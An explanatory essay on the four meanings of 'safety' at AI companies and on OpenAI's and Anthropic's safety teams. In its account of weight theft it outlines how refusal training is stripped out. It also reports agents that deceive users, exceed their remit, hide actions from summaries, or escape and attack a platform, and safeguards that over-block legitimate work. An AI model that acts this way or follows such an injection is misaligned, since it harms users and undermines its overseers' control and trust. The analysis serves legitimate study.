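# What "safety" means inside AI companies, and how they divide it among teams

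## Four meanings of safety in AI companies

AI companies use the word "safety" for four different jobs. One group bans accounts that produce abusive images. Another works out what happens when a medical chatbot gives a wrong dose. A third studies whether a model would disobey the people who made it, and a fourth protects the computers that store the model. The jobs come from different professions, and a company usually assigns them to separate teams under separate managers. This matters most at frontier developers, where one incident can be the responsibility of all four teams or of none. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

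There is no agreed list of these jobs. *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture by Stamos (2026) for a Stanford University course, gives two different lists. The first names four communities (alignment, fairness, trust and safety, and security), and the second names four kinds of problem (existential, operational, misuse and societal). No community in the first list is responsible for accidents, and the second list omits the theft of a model. Safety has four meanings if we go by the work that companies staff.

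| | Trust and safety | Deployment safety engineering | Alignment and catastrophic-risk work | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Users, and the people whom users target | Anyone whom the working product affects | The public at large, and human control over the model | The numbers that make up the trained model |
| From whom or what | People who break the rules | Error, foreseeable use, failure | The model's own aims; people who want weapons or cyberattacks | Thieves, spies, disloyal insiders |
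| Who does the work | Policy writers, investigators, moderators | Product and reliability engineers, testers | Machine-learning researchers; specialists in biology and hacking | Information-security staff |
| How fast they must act | Minutes to days | Before release, then at each fault or update | Years of research; weeks before a launch | Constant watch, and minutes once an intruder is inside |
| What counts as success | Little abuse gets through and few innocent users suffer | The remaining risk is tolerable | The model behaves the same unobserved; safeguards match its abilities | No copy leaves, and nobody alters the original |
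| Profession of origin | Online platforms | Engineering of hazardous systems | AI research | Information security |

Fairness and ethics, such as work against racial bias in a model's answers, often count as a further meaning.

### What each job involves

Trust and safety began at social networks and online marketplaces. Its staff set rules for users, find violations, and remove content or ban accounts. They deal with people who use the model to do harm, for instance by making deepfakes for fraud. This harm is already happening, so the team can't wait for research. Much of the work is automated. Programs called classifiers check what users type and what the model answers, sorting text or images into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Other software looks for groups of accounts that behave oddly. The industry calls such measures safeguards, a term that also covers training a model to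 refuse.

None of these safeguards is completely reliable. Stamos cites a 2025 test in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). Attacks that adapted to the defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Safeguards can also block too much. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both loosened restrictions on weapons-related topics after finding that the restrictions stopped legitimate work. So a trust and safety team aims for a tolerable rate of both missed misuse and blocked legitimate requests, much as a bank does with card fraud.

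Deployment safety engineering means designing and testing a released AI system so that it does little harm through error, foreseeable use or failure. Such harm can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The Stanford lecture uses the example of a Waymo driverless car that hits a pedestrian. The methods come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how bad each one is, and change the design until the remaining risk is tolerable. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply from this tradition to an international scientific report on AI, argues that engineers can design safety only into a whole system, not into a model alone.

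That makes the profession an awkward fit at a frontier developer. Hazard analysis starts from an intended use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. The subject also has little place in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and security. According to a comparison by Stamos, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover misuse and dangerous autonomy but not ordinary operational accidents.

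The third meaning covers two jobs that companies often separate. Alignment is making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Catastrophic-risk work is measuring and limiting a model's potential for mass harm, through misuse (such as weapons or cyberattacks) or loss of human control. People tend to speak of them together because both grew out of AI research and concern very large harms. But alignment research studies what a model would do, while capability evaluations, the standard instrument of catastrophic-risk work, test what it can do, often with its safeguards reduced. A model that follows its user's every wish could be dangerous if the user wants a virus, and a model with bad aims could be too weak to act on them.

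Alignment research and capability evaluations also require different skills. Alignment research is largely machine learning, and one of its problems is how to supervise models with more knowledge than their supervisors. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes many techniques, including debate, in which one AI system defends an answer against another's challenges and a human who could not have checked the answer judges which system won. Capability evaluations need people who know a dangerous subject. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4, more than 50 outside experts in fields such as biology and cybersecurity served as a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Anthropic measures "uplift", which is how much more a bad actor could do with a model than without it. Alignment research runs for years, while an evaluation has to finish before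 the launch. The two jobs still depend on each other, since a model that hid its abilities during a test would make the results unreliable.

Weight security means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft or tampering. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that weights deserve special care because training a leading model takes vast amounts of computing, data and skill, while running a stolen copy takes little more than rented computers. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

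Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes most of the safeguards, because the classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's own servers. The model is still trained to refuse, but that training is easy to undo. Stamos describes a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker gives the model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the internal activity that each set produces, and takes the average difference, called a "refusal direction". Subtracting it from the weights takes minutes on a consumer graphics card, and it removes the model's ability to refuse while leaving its knowledge in place.

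### Security levels for model weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and ability. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the matching class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure at that level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Login with more than one proof of identity |
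| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

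SL3 is the first level to address insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system that stops at SL2. From SL3 up, the measures affect how a company works. Some of the experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The benchmark for SL4 includes a security team with the power to refuse compromises that other parts of the organisation want. That power is a decision right, the recognised authority to make a given decision, which a company cannot get by buying a product.

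In mid-2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) tries to set concrete requirements for it, starting from an existing US government catalogue of security controls. The standard is the product of several months' work with frontier laboratories and government partners.

The original scheme deliberately covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, leaving out tampering and most misuse through a model's ordinary interface. A later RAND report extends it to algorithmic insights, the design know-how scattered across code, documents and employees' heads, which is much harder to contain. RAND did not prescribe which level a given model needs, because that depends on how dangerous the model is. Evaluators are responsible for assessing the danger, so the security team's target at a frontier developer depends on another team's tests.

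### Accident and attack

Engineers had separate words for accidents and attacks long before AI companies existed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a text message that Alice sends Bob over a noisy line. To catch random errors, she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes and compares. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who tampers with messages on purpose, because she can alter the text and compute a matching checksum. To detect Eve's tampering, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that only Alice and Bob hold. The damage to the message may be identical in both cases, but Alice needs a different tool against Eve because Eve, unlike noise, can adapt to the defense.

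Lin and colleagues use intent to separate AI safety, which deals with unintended harm, from AI security, which deals with deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (English title *Not All anquan Is the Same*), offers a rule of thumb from Bloomfield and Rushby based on the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns the reverse. Accordingly, a safety engineer studies hazards and failure rates and stops when the risk is tolerable, whereas a security engineer models attackers, tries to break in, and counts the attack paths that have been closed.

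Zhao was writing for Chinese engineers, whose word *anquan* means both safety and security, and wants them to use *anbao* for security. Suppose the makers of a self-driving car claim to have dealt with every hazardous situation they could identify. If an attacker got round the signature check on software updates and installed one that changes what the car's sensors treat as an obstacle, the claim would no longer hold. Reviewers with a single word for both problems may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never ask for an analysis of attackers. English has separate words, and governments choose between them deliberately. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its mission.

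AI blurs the distinction between safety and security, whether it is drawn by intent or by the direction of harm, because a model can play different roles in an incident. When a spy copies the weights, the model is what needs protecting, and the case is security by both intent and direction. A model can also be the attacker's tool. If a criminal gets one to write malicious code, Lin and colleagues would call this security because the criminal means harm, but by direction it is safety, because the harm goes from the system to other people. Zhao's own table of differences shows the same overlap, listing "foreseeable misuse" as a source of safety risk and "misuse" as a source of security risk.

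The model itself can also be the source of the attack. Suppose an agent, a model that takes many steps by itself with tools such as a browser or a command line, gets around a restriction in order to finish its task. No human intended harm, so a definition based on intent counts this as safety, and Lin and colleagues do classify misaligned objectives that way. But safety engineering developed to deal with problems such as worn parts and tired pilots. A misaligned agent searches for gaps as Eve does, so a defence that assumes blind errors will fail against it, just as the checksum failed against her. The problem therefore needs a security engineer's methods, even though the definitions classify it as safety. The usual advice in older industries is to keep the two disciplines separate and connect them deliberately. Johnson and Kelly, whose framework Zhao summarises, would let each discipline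 run its own procedures and set up fixed mechanisms for exchanging information.

### One incident, four accounts

In an invented case, a software company gives an agent access to its support inbox and its code, and asks it to fix the bugs that customers report. One morning the agent emails a file of passwords to an outside address and puts through a change that switches off a login check. An engineer notices at noon. The inbox contains a message with instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI that reads it to do both. This is a prompt injection, a command hidden in material that a model will read.

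The trust and safety team at the model's developer would see the message as abuse by someone who may have sent it to many other firms. The team would search other customers' traffic for the same text, ban the sender if they have an account, and train a classifier to flag similar messages.

A deployment safety engineer might hardly care who sent the email, since a muddled but innocent one could have caused trouble too. The company let one agent read mail from strangers, hold passwords and change working code without a person approving any of it. The engineer would make the agent ask before sending files outside the company and test its changes in a sandbox, a computing environment from which a program cannot reach real systems.

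An alignment researcher would read the record of the agent's steps to see why it obeyed the hidden text. The agent may have mistaken the text for its employer's wishes. Or it may have known that the text came from someone else, obeyed anyway, and then left the email out of its summary of the morning's work, which would be much worse. In either case, the repair is further training and new tests. Researchers working on catastrophic risk would want to know how far the agent could have gone, and might rebuild the episode as a capability evaluation with a harder target.

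An information-security team would treat this as an intrusion. It would change the passwords, cancel the agent's credentials and read the logs to see what else those credentials gave access to. If the company were itself a frontier developer and the agent ran on its internal network, the team would first check whether any of the credentials gave access to the model weights.

All of these accounts are correct, and a company that acted on only one would miss the repairs that the others call for. Lin and colleagues class prompt injection as a security breach, but they count a model's excessive trust, which makes it easier to manipulate, as an alignment problem. Small changes in the facts would also move the case from one team to another. If there were no white text and the agent sent the passwords because it guessed that a contractor needed them, the security team would have no intruder to shut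 out, and trust and safety would have no account to ban. If an employee had asked for the change to the login check as cover for a theft, the case would be an insider threat, which is harm done by someone with legitimate access.

At noon, nobody knows which of these explanations is true. A company that assigns incidents to teams by cause has to investigate before assigning one, and someone has to be responsible for the investigation until then.

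### The dispute over the word

People have long argued about which of these jobs should be called "AI safety". The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest answer. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. They contrast this with a Catastrophic Conception, under which the term applies mainly to work on disasters from future systems, and an Engineering Conception, under which only work that uses the methods of safety engineering counts. To decide which concept is best, they ask how well each explains why the field's standard topics belong together and whether using it would help to reduce harm.

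Both rivals fail the first test because they leave out too much. A definition limited to catastrophe would exclude most technical work in the field, which consists of experiments on present-day models and has no deep connection to catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces instructions for a bomb, which is the contents of its training data. The Engineering Conception would exclude the theoretical argument that intelligent agents have reason to seek power, which is about as central to the field as anything. For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one built on each concept. The broad community supports whatever reduces harm most, while the other two put some projects at a disadvantage before considering their merits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that catastrophic risks would then get less attention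 by replying that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it did more good. One of their practical conclusions is that AI labs should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. It compares a community defined as backing the most effective work with one that may not, so the former community wins almost by definition. The argument assumes that real organisations can weigh a biased lending model against a small chance of a pandemic on one scale, which is the hard part. It is also about research fields, whereas a company has to finish evaluations before a launch and ban accounts at short notice. A shared definition of safety does not give one team the skills for both.

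In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace how the meaning of "safety" has broadened, without choosing a definition themselves. The psychologist Nick Haslam coined "concept creep" to describe how words about harm, such as "bullying" and "trauma", spread over time, sideways to new kinds of phenomena and downwards to milder ones. Fearnley and Habli start from a dominant definition in safety science, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In AI, they argue, the word has spread sideways to systemic injustice and human extinction, and downwards to everyday mental wellbeing. On this account, the catastrophic meaning is a late addition too, although its defenders often complain that others are diluting the word.

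That result depends on where one starts. Lin and colleagues trace AI safety as a field to worries about superintelligent machines that became prominent in the mid-2000s, which makes extinction the core concern and bias a later addition. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the term's broader meaning is good or bad on balance. They see a benefit in risk assessments that cover more kinds of harm, and in developers having to state which harms they mean. They also see drawbacks in the feuds within the field and the danger that the term will become too broad to guide anyone.

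People who want a narrow meaning tend to argue on practical grounds. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reports the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction, that stopping AIs from killing everyone and getting banks' AIs to lend fairly are different projects and need different names. Albergotti himself draws a comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm, which he says nobody would also ask to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He also worries that using one term for bioweapons and content moderation draws bioweapons, the less partisan problem, into the political dispute over content moderation. The comparison with the agency is fair, but it supports dividing the work more than narrowing the word.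 The agency can leave discrimination alone because another American agency handles it, and a company that narrows "safety" likewise needs somebody else to handle the problems it excludes.

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replies in the same article that the definition was broad from the start and that the people changing it want to narrow it. She says academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems require, and trust and safety teams at technology companies built on their work. Her example of narrowing is the British institute at its founding, but Fearnley and Habli cite the same institute as a case of broadening, because it counted biased outputs and psychological effects among the properties relevant to safety. The evidence mostly supports Albergotti on the history of the phrase "AI safety". He writes that for most of the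 previous decade it was used mainly by a small group worried about catastrophe, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favour the broad meaning, agree that the catastrophic one is as old as the phrase. Nelson's account is stronger on the work itself, since trust and safety teams were dealing with harmful software well before chatbots arrived.

Other critics ask what companies gain from using the word "safety". In *What is Safety?*, Zou, Lima and De (2026) analyse public statements by leading generative AI companies and argue that the language strengthens the companies' legitimacy, makes safety seem inherently experimental and forward-looking, and gives an impression of public participation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, draws on the journalist Karen Hao's reporting for the related charge that executives presented safety as a question of catastrophe and deflected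 attention from nearer concerns such as lost jobs. Public statements are good evidence of what a company wants outsiders to think about, but poor evidence of which team gets the staff or can stop a launch. For example, a company whose executives talk mostly about extinction may still employ many moderators.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, suggests that people can keep working together without agreeing on what "safety" means because it is a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different groups to share while each means something different by it. Wang compares the White House blueprint, which covers discrimination and independent audits, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet the standards of either one and fail those of the other.

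The same looseness can do damage inside a company, because a launch review may record that "safety" approved a product when only one of four teams looked at it. Fearnley and Habli think some separation is worth keeping for this sort of reason. They suggest that even an imperfect distinction can help settle in advance who must prevent a harm, and establish afterwards who should have prevented it.

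## OpenAI: safety teams formed, split and merged, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety work at least seven times between 2023 and 2026. Most of the changes affected only one or two of the four kinds of work, though news reports tend to describe each one as a change to "safety" as a whole. Some changed who did the work, while others changed only whom those people reported to.

### Three teams in place of one

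Until 2023 OpenAI had a trust and safety team much like a social network's. Its job was to stop ChatGPT, and anything else running on OpenAI's models, from generating hate speech, disinformation and similar material, according to *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024). Its leader, Dave Willner, resigned in July 2023, citing the strain on his family life. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took over temporarily, according to *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety, Dave Willner, steps down* (DailyAI, 2023). OpenAI looked for a successor to Willner for months, then quietly gave up in the weeks after the board fired and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

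*OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a news item from The Verge reposted by Techyes, reports that three teams replaced the division. Safety Systems dealt with models in use, and its tasks included protecting users' privacy and reducing false answers, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Superalignment worked on how to control AI more intelligent than people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Preparedness tested models for catastrophic risks.

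Only one of the three teams, Safety Systems, did work similar to the old trust and safety division's, so "replaced" is slightly misleading. Content moderation, which had had its own division, became one of that team's tasks, alongside deployment safety engineering. The other two teams worked on alignment and catastrophic risk, which had never been part of trust and safety. A separate security team continued to handle weight security.

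The first *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2023) published that December, explains how the teams were to work together and makes Preparedness responsible for assembling a complete picture of severe risk. Preparedness ran evaluations in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. It scored each model before and after safeguards were applied, and OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Preparedness also collected proposals for safeguards from Safety Systems, Superalignment and the security team, and sent regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group, a new committee of staff from across the company.

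Superalignment lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into its wider research effort (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's role, according to The Decoder. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) fell from about 30 to about 16 that year. His count concerns long-term research and gives little information about the people who moderated content or built safeguards.

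The Preparedness team kept its name but lost its first two heads. OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in early 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team, as Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, learned from his LinkedIn page. In April 2025, more than a year before the dispute over whether the team still existed, a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread preparedness work across several teams.

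Lists of safety teams that OpenAI has closed usually include two smaller groups. AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the other group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the group in 2024 to promote the company's mission, and that all seven of its employees moved to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". By Platformer's description, the group explained the mission to staff and the public and did not research whether models obey, so closing it did not move any of the four kinds of safety work. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor of Superalignment, though the resemblance is mostly in the name.

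### Safety moves under research

The changes of 2026 mattered more, although at first they moved nobody to a different team. In March Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres, The Information reported. Oversight of safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and oversight of security to Greg Brockman, the president, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which also cites The Information.

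Until then, the people who tested models and the people who guarded the weights had reported to the same executive. Afterwards, only Altman was above both groups, and he had just decided to focus on other work. Brockman was an unusual choice to supervise security, given that an organisation chart The Information updated the same month describes him as spending most of his time writing code.

OpenAI's safety work was by now divided among specialised teams. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on OpenAI's board, listed them in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman, according to Techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. Safety Systems built guardrails and ran evaluations, Preparedness applied the framework, an alignment team helped to train models, and a model policy team wrote the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Other teams carried out investigations.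 Kolter said some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness continued in other teams. The Techyes figure of about 200 people is under 5% of the roughly 4,500 whom The Information counted at the company in March.

In July Chen combined safety and research at the next level down. In a memo that WIRED obtained, he told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Heidecke's job had covered alignment of released models as well as the preparedness evaluations, so the change affected three of the four meanings of safety, all except weight security.

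At the start of March, safety was under the chief executive's direct oversight, but by the end of July the head of safety reported to a vice president, who reported to the research chief. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* adds that Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July. It cites a WIRED report that the teams handling alignment for the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.

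### The dispute over Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The timing drew attention because OpenAI had recently disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added a denial at the top from an OpenAI spokesperson, who told the site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

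The two accounts agree on most of the facts. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams took over the work by subject, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI's spokesperson described research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, and said they all report to Jain. The accounts differ on whether people with those jobs and a shared manager still make up a team.

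The word "disbanded" is supported by the fact that the team lost its head. OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that the company still had a head of preparedness in July. According to TNW, he now works on self-improving AI, which is only one of the subjects he used to oversee. On the other hand, OpenAI's spokesperson had described much the same distribution of work in April 2025, when nobody reported that the team had closed. Most likely, the work continued but the company no longer had a senior manager whose whole job was catastrophic risk. Jain can see across the subjects, but she is also responsible for guardrails and everything else in Safety Systems.

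TNW goes further in its original article, wrongly claiming that a named team used to own the decision that a model was too dangerous. Preparedness gathered the evidence, but OpenAI's own rules gave the assessment to the Safety Advisory Group and the decision to the chief executive. TNW also claims that the decision afterwards belonged to unnamed people in the teams shipping the product, but OpenAI's reply weakens that claim by naming Jain.

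Events in August support the claim that the work went on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company determined on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the framework's highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI slowed development, including by pausing one kind of training for models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Someone at OpenAI was therefore still making the judgement the team existed to make about a week after the date the Financial Times gave for the team's end, though TNW points out that the company has not said who.

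### Who can stop a model

The formal power to release a model barely shifted as OpenAI's safety teams changed. The second version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the decision among three parties.

| Body | Members | What it can decide | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Staff whom OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms | Whether to recommend a release, ask for more tests, or ask for stronger safeguards | Leadership can reject its advice or act without it |
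| OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive, or someone he designates | Every release, and how much remaining risk to accept | The board can reverse the decision |
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the board | Whether to review a decision or demand reports | Relies on leadership for much of its information |

The Safety Advisory Group works from two reports on each model covered by the framework. One covers what the model can do, and the other covers the planned safeguards and how well they work. The group assesses whether the remaining risk of severe harm is small enough, and its chair settles disagreements. The group has some power of its own because it approves the threat models, which describe how a model could cause a disaster and determine what the evaluations look for.

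But the group cannot block anything, and the framework states that it has no ability to "filibuster". The people it advises appoint its members, and the framework says their recommendations should be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI does undertake to document the group's reasoning, so if a chief executive ignored a warning, there would be a written record that he had received it. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation.

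The Safety and Security Committee has more authority but less contact with the work. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, days after dissolving Superalignment, and Altman was one of its first members. By September he had left and Kolter had become chair. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and oversees safety and security across OpenAI. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) says the committee can delay a release until its concerns are resolved. The *Preparedness Framework*, published two months later, says instead that the committee can review decisions and the board may reverse them. Either way, this is the only formal veto over a release outside the chief executive's office, and the people who hold it do not work on the models.

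One power over training, rather than release, moved to ordinary staff in August 2026. OpenAI's monitoring software now alerts the safety, security and research teams together if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing. The company expects those teams to pause the activity, without going to a committee, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

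The framework covers a narrow range of harms. It defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would handle that risk through the Model Spec, its rules on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. A risk that had been part of catastrophic-risk work became mostly a matter for trust and safety, without any team having to close.

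This system does not cover decisions about individual users, which can also be matters of life and death. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse monitoring flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenes of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees discussed what to do and that some wanted to warn the police. The company banned the account but did not report it, because its rule required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened the rule to allow referrals even when a user had not discussed a target, a method and a time, and that it would have reported this account under the new rule. Monitoring and staff had caught the case, but the threshold for reporting it outside the company was too high. A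 capability evaluation would not have helped, because it tests what a model can do and the question here was about a person.

### Inside research or apart from it

Chen argued for the July merger by saying that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A team that sees a model only when it is finished can ask for a filter or a delay, but not for different training. He also wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models faster and that release cycles had become much shorter, which leaves less time for a check at the end. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where warnings get filed, because the people who write the assessments are not those closest to the models.

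Critics of the merger worry that a safety team inside research has too little leverage, because it has to ask its own boss to delay the boss's product. aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* makes this objection by tracing the reporting line from the safety teams to Glaese and from Glaese to Chen, and says the structure matters more than the number of people who have left. A separate team can report bad news without going through the people whose work it criticises. RAND has the same concern about the security of model weights when it asks for a security team that can refuse compromises.

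The other argument for a separate team is that somebody should be able to see all the safety work. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so siloed that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. Splitting the work by subject could make this worse, because a model's hacking skill, its honesty and the security of the computers that contain it may each look acceptable to a specialist but be dangerous in combination.

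Embedding a safety team helps when the company would act on a danger if it knew about it in time, and separating the team helps when the company knows and would rather not act. Which failure is more likely depends on the kind of safety work. There is a strong case for putting alignment inside research, because models acquire their behaviour in training. Judging whether a finished model is too dangerous to sell is closer to an audit, which most people would want to be independent of sales. Trust and safety has less to gain from either arrangement, since much of its work starts after launch. A company could embed alignment and keep the judging of finished models separate, but OpenAI's merger put both under one vice president.

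Soon after the teams merged, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people had expected the model to be much better at doing tasks without human assistance, so the fault affected its main selling point.

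Two months after the merger, a company whose safety teams reported to research gave up a major release on safety grounds, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the critics' case. It also supports embedding alignment staff, in particular, in research. Deception is not one of the framework's three tracked categories, and the framework treats it mainly as evidence about whether safeguards will hold, but staff who work on a model's training are well placed to notice it. OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, that could block even internal use. A test that a model has to pass gives the people who run it some leverage, whoever their manager is.

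The decision is weaker evidence about independence. Jain announced it, but under the framework Altman or his delegate had the authority to make it, so the announcement does not show how hard the safety staff had to push. OpenAI also had business reasons to hold the model back. An agent that deceives its users and opens apps without permission is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and the company was still under scrutiny for the Hugging Face incident. It also had other models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. A harder test would be whether OpenAI held back a model that customers loved, whose risks fell on other people, and for which it had no substitute ready.

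The episode also didn't go quite as Chen's argument would predict. If safety staff had been shaping the model from the start, they would ideally have found the deception well before a launch was planned. Instead, OpenAI shelved the model within weeks of the planned date, which looks a lot like the final checkpoint that the merger was supposed to improve on. Two months may have been too short for the new structure to influence a model already in development. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). That would move the check earlier, from launch to training.

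As for the single overall view, GPT-6.1 hardly tested it, because deception and overstepping are things that alignment tests can find on their own.

OpenAI has since sought some of the missing independence from outside the company. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors get some of the access that embedded staff have and do not report to Chen, but they still work in a building that OpenAI controls.

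## Anthropic: separate teams for misuse, alignment and security

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides its safety work roughly according to the four meanings of safety. The Safeguards team deals with people who misuse Claude, an alignment team studies the model's own aims, the Frontier Red Team measures dangerous abilities, and a security department protects the weights and the company's computers. A written policy on catastrophic risk links their work, though Anthropic loosened the policy in February 2026.

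### The teams and what they pass on

Safeguards is largely a trust and safety team. Anthropic calls the team "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" in a job advertisement, *Software Engineer, Safeguards*, and prefers applicants who have worked on spam, fraud or abuse. The engineers build software that detects forbidden uses of Claude, acts on some cases automatically and sends others to analysts. A Threat Intelligence team also looks for sophisticated misuse by comparing patterns of use with outside data on threats, according to Anthropic's transparency pages.

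The department also does some catastrophic-risk work. In a 2025 hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, Safeguards staff described classifiers that check every turn of a conversation with Claude Opus for dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic calls them constitutional classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules.

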